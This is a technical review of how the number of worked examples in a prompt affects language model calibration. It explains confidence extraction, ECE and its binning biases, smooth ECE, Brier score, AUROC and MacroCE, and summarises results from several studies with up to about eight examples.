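# How the number of examples in a prompt affects the calibration of language models

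## Learning from examples in a prompt, and what calibration means

In-context learning gets a language model to perform a task by placing solved examples of it in the prompt. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change. Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model gives its answers and how often those answers are correct. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This matters to someone who uses a prompt to sort customer reviews or flag toxic messages and must decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a person. The model's own probability is the obvious guide, provided the model is well calibrated.

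Here is a prompt with two examples, about the shortest that still shows the idea:

> Review: The battery died within a week. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: Light, quick and quiet. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: I expected more for the price. Sentiment:

The model continues the text, and if it has picked up the pattern, it gives "negative" most of the probability for the next word. In papers, *k* is the number of examples. This prompt has two, so it is a two-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, only the question and perhaps an instruction.

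For several years the number of examples, *k*, stayed small because the whole prompt had to fit in the context window, the longest text a model can take in at once. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and earlier models could take only a few thousand, according to *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024). That study used Llama 3.1, which could take 128,000 tokens, and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, which could take one and two million. *You don't need long context* (2026) used about 256,000 tokens or more as the standard for frontier models as of November 2026. If each example is a fifty-token review, 256,000 tokens can hold about five thousand examples.

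Researchers use the term many-shot learning when a prompt contains roughly a hundred or more examples. According to *AdapShot* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues began studying it systematically in 2024 and found large gains from hundreds of examples. Bertsch and colleagues then found that performance kept improving, particularly on tasks with many possible labels. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning*, however, performance rose with the number of examples, flattened, and began to fall as the prompt approached the size of the context window. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) also cites earlier work in which the longest prompt did not always give the best result. These findings concern how good the answers are. Studying whether the model's confidence changes to match requires a number for that confidence.

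### Reading a probability from the model

At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u)}$$

After the last "Sentiment:" above, the model might assign a probability of 0.54 to "negative", 0.06 to "positive" and 0.40 to everything else, such as "mixed" or a line break. The task allows only two labels, so the experimenter drops the rest and renormalises, which gives 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. This is the model's confidence in "negative", conditional on it giving an allowed label. Another prompt could yield the same 0.90 with hardly any probability on other outputs.

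Labels of several tokens make more trouble. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, multiplied the probabilities of an answer's tokens, each conditional on the ones before it, and then divided by the total over all candidate answers:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad P_N(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)}$$

With this method, the wording of an answer strongly affects its probability. In one of their questions, the correct answer, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, while its paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by listing the options with letters in the prompt, so that each answer was a single token. They pointed out that without a visible list, the model spreads probability over "Washington",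 "George Washington, the first US president" and other forms of the same answer.

Letters are awkward when a task has sixty labels. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, arrange the labels in a tree instead. Their example has four labels: card_arrived, card_declined, card_in_transit and cash_transferred. The first fork is between "card" and "cash". After "card" come "_arrived", "_declined" and "_in", and after "card_in" only "_transit" remains, with probability 1. They apply the softmax at each fork to only the permitted branches, then multiply the probabilities along the path to get the label's probability. If "card" gets 0.8 and "_in" gets 0.5, card_in_transit gets 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4.

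Two papers can report different confidences for the same model and prompt if one uses the tree and the other uses the single division at the end. When most of the probability after "card" falls on words outside the list, the single division lowers the confidence in every label that starts with "card", but the tree does not.

Another way to measure confidence in free-text answers is to sample repeatedly. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew fifty responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. Sampling can also help when a company's interface exposes too few token probabilities, although Dhar and colleagues note that the cost rises quickly.

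### Two definitions of calibration

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the common example of a weather forecaster to explain three increasingly strict requirements for calibration. The weakest requires the average forecast probability of rain to match the share of rainy days. The next requires the same match on only the days when the forecast exceeded some threshold. The strictest, from a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid, requires a match at every forecast value, so it should rain on about 10% of the days with a 10% forecast and on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

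A classifier with more than two labels produces a whole vector of probabilities, $q(X)$, for an input $X$ whose true label is $Y$. Full calibration, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, call canonical, takes all the inputs that received the same vector $p$ and requires every entry to match the frequencies:

$$P\big(Y = y \mid q(X) = p\big) = p_y \quad \text{for every label } y \text{ and every vector } p$$

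Confidence calibration checks only the top answer $\hat y(X)$, the label with the highest probability:

$$P\big(Y = \hat y(X) \mid \max_y q_y(X) = c\big) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

Suppose a forecaster announces 60% sun, 30% rain and 10% snow, and days with this forecast turn out sunny 60% of the time, rainy 10% and snowy 30%. The forecaster passes the confidence test because the probability of the most likely outcome, sun, is correct, but fails the full test because the probabilities of rain and snow are wrong. Road crews who relied on the forecast would see snow three times as often as they expected.

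Even with two labels, a model can meet the confidence definition and fail the full one. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it answers "positive" at 80% confidence, and 90% of the time when it answers "negative" at 80% confidence. If the two answers are equally common, its overall accuracy at that confidence is 80%, so it passes the confidence test. This is a concern for in-context learning because a prompt can bias a model towards one label whatever the input, and a family of methods exists to remove that bias. Most experiments still use the confidence definition, typically through expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Testing the full definition requires many predictions with nearly the same probability vector, which are rare when there are dozens of labels.

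### What a calibrated model can still lack

Zhang and colleagues describe calibration as a measure of how faithful a model's uncertainty is. Here, "faithful" means that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence, about ten will be wrong, and a business can plan for that many errors. Calibration doesn't show which answers are wrong or how the model arrived at its confidence.

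A predictor can be well calibrated without being informative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives a similar example for text, in which a predictor that always assigns each token its overall frequency, regardless of context, is fully calibrated. A model that assigns a 50% probability to each label on a balanced set of positive and negative reviews is also fully calibrated. Low calibration error with no examples in the prompt (*k* = 0) may therefore mean only that the model can't tell which answer is right and its probabilities reflect that. If the error rises with the first few examples, the model may still have become far more useful, so calibration is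 hard to interpret without also reporting accuracy.

Calibration is also measured over a set of questions rather than a single answer, so it depends on which questions are in the set. Suppose that when a model is 80% confident, it is right on 95% of film reviews and 65% of restaurant reviews. If the set contains equal numbers of each, the model is right 80% of the time and so is calibrated at this confidence level. For someone who has only restaurant reviews, it is badly overconfident, even though the model and its answers are the same.

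Uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced or removed with more data. For example, after two labelled reviews it may be unclear whether "negative" covers mild disappointment, and further examples could settle this. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data is added. For example, careful human labellers may disagree on how to label "I expected more for the price", and no number of examples would make them agree.

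A calibrated probability can contain both kinds. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that for a fully calibrated predictor the two add up exactly to its average entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

$$\mathbb{E}\,H(q(X)) = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid q(X))}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The second term is the information about the answer that the input contains but the prediction doesn't use. Suppose the rainy town has two equally common kinds of day, one with a 50% chance of rain and the other with a 10% chance. A forecaster who can tell them apart and one who always announces 30% are both calibrated. The first has an average entropy of 0.73 bits, all of it aleatoric. The second has 0.88 bits, and the extra 0.15 is epistemic.

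### Why training on text might produce calibrated probabilities

A base model learns only to predict text. Training adjusts its weights to lower the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that lowering this loss brings the model's distribution closer to that of the data. A model that matched the data perfectly would be calibrated on it. No real model does, but the argument for calibration requires much less than a perfect match.

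Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on 60% of them. If each question has two possible answers, the model's average log loss on the group is 0.696 (in natural logarithms). Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. This change requires only a rule that maps one confidence level to another, without any new knowledge about the questions, and they argue that training should not miss such easy improvements.

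Kalai and colleagues give a short version of the argument. They take all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$, and renormalise. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ has the same magnitude as the gap between the total probability the model gives those texts and how often they occur. If the gap is not zero, slightly raising or lowering $s$ reduces the loss, so training has not reached a local minimum. The zero-gap condition covers only a single threshold, and a model that spreads its probability uniformly also meets it.

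Nakkiran and colleagues prove the stronger result that a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no reweighting of its top answer based only on its confidence can lower its loss on that set. They explicitly assume that ordinary training reaches this state, at least for reweightings that are easy to learn. For longer answers, they add the condition that the model must be able to predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first word.

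The prediction holds up very well on ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured 23 base models, from 14 million to 72 billion parameters, on web pages collected in August 2026, and found average gaps between confidence and accuracy of only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. These models were trained to continue web pages, so answering questions is a harder test. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues found that T5, BART and GPT-2, all long since superseded, were poorly calibrated when answering questions. Nakkiran and colleagues tested newer base models on trivia and mathematics, and found that nearly all were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence.

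The argument is weaker for a task newly made up in a prompt. Miscalibration raises the average training loss only in proportion to how often the situation occurs. If one token in a million of the training text came from situations like the one above, correcting the 70% confidence would lower the average loss by about 0.00000002, which is a very weak training signal. The argument of Nakkiran and colleagues therefore requires the loss to be locally optimal on each set of questions separately. They find this plausible when the set resembles a reasonably large part of the training text, but would not expect it on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions built around common human misconceptions. A prompt with thirty labelled support tickets falls somewhere in between. The web has many lists and quizzes with a repeating format, but the labels, and what the user means by them, may exist nowhere else.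 Many of the models people use have also had further training with reinforcement learning, to which the log-loss argument does not apply.

Nakkiran and colleagues used five examples in every prompt. Their results show that base models can be calibrated with five examples, but not whether the examples improved calibration.

Examples should help, because they show the allowed labels, how common each one is and what the user means by them. The task therefore becomes more familiar as the number of examples, *k*, grows. An ideal reasoner who updated on each example by the rules of probability would be calibrated at every *k*, with confidence rising only as fast as accuracy. A language model may instead treat three examples as much stronger evidence than they are, so that its confidence rises faster than its accuracy.

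The reports so far disagree. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved between zero and five examples. Zhang and colleagues found that calibration error rose with accuracy over the first few examples and fell later. In October 2026, Dhar and colleagues found that accuracy usually rose with more examples, while calibration error improved only a little and, on some tasks, changed erratically or got worse. It is still unclear whether adding examples brings confidence closer to accuracy, and if so, for which models and with how many examples.

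## How calibration error is measured

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Computing this average gap between confidence and accuracy exactly would require the model's accuracy at every separate confidence value. But a model that answers one question with a confidence of 0.8132 may never produce that number again, and a single answer is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore group predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare the averages within each bin. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the formula is

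$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a bin, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. A bin with 40% of the predictions has 40% of the weight. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82 calibration measures, but publications usually report ECE, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026).

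Suppose a model labels 100 reviews as positive or negative. With two labels, its confidence is never below 0.5, so five bins of width 0.1 are enough:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.56 | 7 | 0.70 | +0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10 | 0.65 | 6 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
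| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 0.85 | 15 | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 40 | 0.96 | 36 | 0.90 | −0.06 | 0.024 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.063, which some papers would print as 6.3. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points below the diagonal are bins where the model is overconfident.

### How the bins affect the result

Merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Merging the first two bins in the table gives one bin with an average confidence of 0.605 and an accuracy of 0.65, and the ECE drops from 0.063 to 0.053. With a single bin for all 100 predictions, it drops to 0.035. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) raise this cancellation as one of their main objections to ECE.

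The bins in the table have equal width. To make equal-count bins (also called "equal-mass" bins), researchers sort the predictions by confidence and put the same number in each bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes fifteen equal-width bins as the most popular choice. Kadavath and colleagues used ten equal-count bins.

The choice between equal-width and equal-count bins matters most when a model is very confident. Suppose half of its answers have a confidence of 0.92 and are right 98% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 93% of the time. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.955, so the ECE is zero. Ten equal-count bins separate the two halves and give an ECE of 0.06. So if adding examples pushes most confidences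 above 0.9, equal-width bins measure calibration more coarsely as *k* grows. In simulations modelled on image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave estimates closer to the true error, though Si and colleagues found little difference between the two methods on question answering.

There is no correct number of bins either. Too few bins let errors cancel, and too many leave each bin with too few predictions to measure accuracy reliably. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the size of the test set, and Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived an optimal number from bounds on the estimate's bias. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no method, with or without bins, can estimate the exact error consistently without further assumptions.

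Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, measure calibration error without bins. They object that a tiny change in a model's predictions can cause a large change in its ECE. Suppose half the statements in a quiz are true, and a model gives every statement a 50% chance of being true, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the probability rises to 50.1% for the true statements and falls to 49.9% for the false ones, the exact ECE rises from 0 to 0.499, because every statement at 50.1% is true and every statement at 49.9% is false. Binned ECE rises by the same amount if two bins meet at 0.5, but stays at 0 if one bin runs from 0.45 to 0.55.

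Smooth ECE starts from the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer. A right answer at 0.8 has a difference of +0.2, and a wrong one −0.8. The method spreads each difference over neighbouring confidence levels in a bell curve, adds up the curves, and takes the area between the total and zero:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \bigg|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, f_i)\,(y_i - f_i)\bigg|\,dt$$

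In this formula, $f_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, folded back at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside the range. Differences at similar confidences still cancel, as they do within a bin, but there are no bin edges for a prediction to cross. A wider curve allows more cancelling, so the result shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. The method uses the one width at which the result equals $\sigma$. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that this value is at least half the distance between the model's predictions and the nearest perfectly calibrated ones, and at most twice the square root of that distance.

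Dhar and colleagues report smooth ECE, whereas Zhang and colleagues use ten bins. The two methods can give different results on the same data. In the opening illustration of *Smooth ECE*, fifteen bins give 0.161 and smoothing gives 0.138. It is therefore safer to compare how the error changes with *k* across papers than to compare the figures. Błasiok and Nakkiran, who proposed smooth ECE, still consider one bin per value reasonable for a model that produces only a few distinct confidences, such as multiples of 10%.

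### The limit on overconfidence

ECE leaves out the direction of the error. In the table, the overconfident bins contribute 0.049 and the underconfident bin 0.014. The difference, 0.035, equals the average confidence over all 100 answers (0.825) minus the accuracy (0.79). This is true of any set of predictions, so with $O$ for the overconfident part and $U$ for the underconfident part,

$$O = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{ECE} + \mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc}), \qquad U = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{ECE} - \mathrm{conf} + \mathrm{acc})$$

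where conf and acc are now averages over the whole test set. A paper that prints average confidence next to accuracy and ECE therefore lets its readers work out both parts.

When a paper leaves out average confidence, accuracy alone still limits $O$. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the gap in an overconfident bin cannot exceed the share of wrong answers in that bin. Adding over the overconfident bins gives

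$$O = \sum_{\text{overconfident } m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\text{overconfident } m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(1 - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big) \;\le\; 1 - \mathrm{acc}$$

The last step holds because the wrong answers in those bins are a subset of all the wrong answers. The rest of the ECE is underconfidence, so $U \ge \mathrm{ECE} - (1 - \mathrm{acc})$. If a model is 95% accurate and its ECE is 0.15, at most 0.05 of that is overconfidence and at least 0.10 is underconfidence.

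When the ECE is more than twice the error rate, most of it must come from underconfidence, because overconfidence can contribute at most the error rate. This bound also applies to smooth ECE and, because it holds in each run, to averages over several runs. The underconfidence term $U$ cannot exceed the accuracy, so a model that is right 10% of the time and has an ECE of 0.40 is mostly overconfident.

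### A better model with a worse ECE

A model's ECE can rise even as its accuracy improves. For example, a model might have the same confidence in every answer on a quiz with five options per question. Without examples in the prompt, its confidence is 0.35 and its accuracy is 0.36, so its ECE is 0.01. With examples, its confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.80, so its ECE is 0.15. The ECE is fifteen times higher, although the model now gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong instead of 64.

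The Brier score combines both changes. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)^2$$

If every answer has confidence $c$ and a share $a$ of the answers is right, this becomes

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first term is the squared calibration gap, and the second is the uncertainty left for someone who knows only the overall accuracy. The score is 0.0001 + 0.2304 = 0.2305 without examples and 0.0225 + 0.1600 = 0.1825 with them. Adding examples made the calibration term worse but improved the second term by more.

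The rise in ECE is still a problem for some users. Suppose a business accepts any answer with a confidence above 90% and sends the rest to a person. When the prompt has no examples, no answer passes the threshold, so a person checks them all. Adding examples pushes every answer above the threshold, so the business accepts them all unchecked and gets 20 errors per 100 answers, when the model's confidence implied five.

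The Brier score of the top answer can rank a much less accurate model above a more accurate one. The term $a(1-a)$ is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks in both directions, so a calibrated model that is right 10% of the time scores 0.09, which is better than the 0.16 of a calibrated model that is right 80% of the time. This could easily happen on a task with sixty labels, where accuracy without examples may be very low.

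Dhar and colleagues use the multi-class version, which adds up the squared differences over all the labels and doesn't have this flaw. If both models are fully calibrated and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 59 labels, the 10% model scores 0.98 and the 80% model scores 0.36. On a task with two labels, the multi-class score is double the top-answer score. A model that always gives each label 50% scores 0.25 on the top-answer version, the chance level that Kadavath and colleagues quote, and 0.5 on the multi-class version.

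### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, just as a forecaster can be well calibrated by giving a 30% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE.

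AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

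AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration. If each confidence $f$ above becomes $0.9 + f/10$, the right answers move to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96 and the wrong ones to 0.97 and 0.95. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but average confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.97, while only 60% of the answers are right.

AUROC is also hard to compare across values of *k* because the set of wrong answers changes. Adding a few examples to the prompt may correct the mistakes the model was unsure about but leave the confident ones. AUROC can then fall even though the model still correctly answers every question it got right before.

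Si and colleagues proposed a macro-averaged calibration error, MacroCE, that gives right and wrong answers equal weight however many there are of each:

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\underset{\text{right answers}}{\mathrm{mean}}(1 - f_i) + \underset{\text{wrong answers}}{\mathrm{mean}}(f_i)\Big)$$

One objection to averaging calibration error over all answers is that when wrong answers are rare, high confidence in them hardly affects the average, even though such errors can do serious harm. Another is that users need confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones more than they need it to match average accuracy.

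MacroCE measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not how well calibrated the model is. It equals (1 − d)/2, where d is the average confidence on right answers minus the average confidence on wrong answers. Raising every confidence by five points leaves it unchanged. A model with the same confidence in every answer scores 0.5 whether or not that confidence matches its accuracy. A model minimises MacroCE by giving 100% confidence to every answer that is more likely than average to be right and 0% to the rest, which a calibrated model would not do.

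In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate how MacroCE differs from ECE with two predictions, a wrong one at confidence 1 and a right one at confidence 0. If both are in the same bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0 while MacroCE is 1. This difference depends on the predictions sharing a bin. With ten bins, they would be in the first and last bins, and the ECE would also be 1. In the paper's tests on a GPT-3 model, asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered ECE and raised MacroCE.

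Predictive entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. It doesn't measure calibration, because it is calculated without the correct answers. With two labels, a model that is 99% confident in every answer has an entropy of 0.08 bits. If it is right 90% of the time, it is overconfident by nine percentage points. A calibrated model with the same accuracy and equal confidence in every answer would have an entropy of 0.47 bits. When entropy falls as examples are added, the model has become more confident, but accuracy is also needed to determine whether that confidence is justified.

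### Why a perfect model does not score zero

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE on a test of ordinary size. Suppose its confidences are all very close to 80%, and in the long run it is right 80% of the time. A test of 300 questions with ten equal-count bins puts 30 answers in each. A bin should contain 24 right answers, but by chance it may contain 22 or 27. The standard deviation of a bin's accuracy is

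$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073$$

For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, which here is 0.058. Some bins are too high and others too low, but ECE takes absolute values, so they don't cancel. The expected ECE is about 0.06, all of it noise. For $M$ equal-count bins, $n$ questions and a confidence of $p$, this noise floor is approximately

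$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 3,000 questions it would be 0.018.

Every run has the same upward bias, so averaging over repeated runs reduces the scatter but not the bias. Ten independent runs of this test would average about 0.058 with a standard error of about 0.004, which looks like firm evidence of miscalibration in a model that has none. Zhang and colleagues report the mean of ten runs of each experiment, and Dhar and colleagues mostly use ten runs of 300 questions, so the bias remains in their figures. Smooth ECE has a different floor, but it cannot go below zero either, so noise inflates it too.

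The floor also depends on the model's confidence. With 300 questions and ten bins, it is about 0.07 at 50% confidence and 0.03 at 95%. If adding examples to the prompt raises a model's confidence from 50% to 95% and it stays perfectly calibrated, its measured ECE will fall by more than half. The drop would look like better calibration, although the model had only become more accurate.

Roelofs and colleagues found in their simulations that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. With fewer than 500 predictions, they could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10 points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 predictions. They recommend two corrections. One estimates the noise in each bin and subtracts it. The other, which they developed, increases the number of equal-count bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes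 the upward bias to using the same data to estimate accuracy at each confidence level and to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it uses separate data to measure the gap.

Simulation can also find the floor for a particular experiment. The simulation keeps the model's confidences, randomly marks each answer right with probability equal to its confidence, and computes the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs expected from a perfectly calibrated model with those confidences. If the measured ECE is within that range, the test has not detected miscalibration. Lane describes a closely related procedure called consistency resampling.

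### Comparing different numbers of examples

An experiment that varies *k*, the number of examples in the prompt, should use the same test questions at every *k*. Otherwise a change in ECE may come from easier questions or a different mix of labels. Using the same questions also makes the comparison less noisy, since a question that is hard with four examples is also hard with eight.

Each *k* needs several random draws of examples, because one set of eight may lead to different confidences from another. It helps if the larger prompts contain the smaller ones, so that a sixteen-example prompt is the eight-example prompt plus eight more. The difference between their results is then due to the additional examples rather than to a different selection.

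ECE can be computed across many prompts or for each prompt separately. Zhang and colleagues sample new examples for every test question, so each of their ECE values combines results from many prompts. If the model is overconfident with some prompts and underconfident with others, the errors can cancel, as with the film and restaurant reviews earlier. A company that writes one prompt and runs it on fifty thousand reviews is exposed to that prompt's full error. The relevant measures for that company are the ECE of each prompt and how much it varies between prompts. However, each prompt then needs its own large test set to keep the noise floor low.

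For each *k*, the results should include accuracy and average confidence next to the ECE, to show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average. They should also state the number of questions, the type and number of bins, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. The change in ECE from one *k* to the next also needs an error estimate, which researchers can get by repeatedly resampling the test questions and the example draws. In the 300-question test above, the ECE of a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a difference of a point or two between four examples and eight could easily be due to chance.

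## Experiments with up to about twenty examples

A few examples in the prompt usually make a language model more accurate. Their effect on its calibration depends heavily on how well the model does the task without them, so experiments with short prompts have produced seemingly contradictory results.

### Multiple-choice questions with zero and five examples

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with lettered options from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of varied tasks. The five-shot prompts contained random examples from the same task as the question. Calibration was typically good without examples and improved with five.

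This comparison includes only *k* = 0 and *k* = 5, so it would not show whether the error rose at one or two examples and fell again by five. The calibration curves also combine all the tasks, so opposite errors on different tasks can cancel.

In one variation, the researchers took MMLU, a four-option exam covering many academic subjects, and replaced the last option with "none of the above". The largest model chose this option too rarely with five examples in the prompt, and increasing the number to twenty did not help. If each option is right equally often, "none of the above" was the answer in about five of the twenty examples, so the model made little use of reasonable evidence of how common that answer was.

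### From zero to eight examples, task by task

Zhang and colleagues measured calibration at more values of *k*: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. They mainly used Meta's LLaMA base models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Their main finding is that calibration first gets worse as *k* grows, and then gets better.

The table gives their ten-run averages for the largest model. The first four are classification tasks. In AG News the model sorts news articles by topic, in SST-2 it labels film reviews as positive or negative, and in RTE and CB it decides whether a passage supports a statement. The other four are question-answering tasks, in which the model writes an explanation before its answer.

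| Task | ECE, *k* = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | Accuracy, *k* = 0 | 1 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.370 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| RTE | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.672 | 0.742 | 0.752 |
| CB | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.216 | 0.217 | 0.192 | 0.181 | 0.500 | 0.696 | 0.796 |
| SST-2 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.080 | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.964 |
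| StrategyQA | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.450 | 0.619 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.253 | 0.283 | 0.289 | 0.356 | 0.589 | 0.653 |
| World Tree | 0.112 | 0.211 | 0.251 | 0.185 | 0.206 | – | 0.534 | 0.570 | – |
| OpenBookQA | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.255 | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.191 | 0.386 | 0.561 | 0.662 |

SST-2 is the only dataset in the table that fully matches the headline result. Its error roughly doubles with the first example, then falls with every larger prompt and ends slightly below its starting point. On CB and OpenBookQA the error also peaks early and then falls, but with eight examples it is still more than two and a half times its zero-shot value on CB and more than five times on OpenBookQA. World Tree has an early peak too, but a prompt with eight of its examples did not fit in the model's context window.

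The remaining rows look different. On CommonsenseQA, the error rises from 0.048 to 0.290 with two examples and is still 0.289 with eight. On AG News, the first example cuts the error from 0.261 to 0.043, and later ones change it little. On RTE, the error settles at around 0.05 after the first example. On StrategyQA, it drops from 0.204 to about 0.15, with a small increase along the way.

Averaged over the seven tasks with a full set of results, ECE rises from 0.103 with no examples to 0.169 with one or two, then falls to 0.156 with three, 0.150 with four and 0.143 with eight. The later examples therefore reverse less than half of that increase.

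How the error changes with the number of examples depends more on the task than on the model. Zhang and colleagues also ran the four classification tasks on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, for a total of five base models. On SST-2, all five had their highest error with one example and a much lower error with eight. On CB, all five had a higher error with eight examples than with none. On AG News, the error ended lower than it started for four of the models and slightly higher for the smallest LLaMA model.

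### Confidence that rises too slowly, or too fast

On SST-2, the increase in ECE comes mostly from underconfidence. With one example, the 30-billion-parameter model is 93.0% accurate, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.070 of its ECE of 0.163, and underconfidence must account for at least 0.093. The model's average confidence is therefore at least two points below its accuracy. The one example had raised accuracy by 32 points, and confidence did not rise enough to match. With eight examples, ECE falls to 0.080, of which at least 0.044 is underconfidence.

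This kind of error wastes effort. If a company had staff check the reviews labeled with low confidence, many of those labels would already be right.

With four examples, LLaMA models of all three sizes were overconfident on all four question-answering tasks, which is more dangerous than being underconfident. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, nearly all the answers from the two larger models had a confidence above 0.8, although the largest model was right only about 65% of the time. In a random sample of 100 questions, Zhang and colleagues found that a larger share of the wrong answers had high confidence when the prompt contained more examples.

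The number of examples may not be the only thing that changes in these four tasks. Each example contains a written explanation, and the prompts printed in the paper have no separate instruction to explain. The first example may therefore be what gets the model to write explanations, which can themselves affect confidence.

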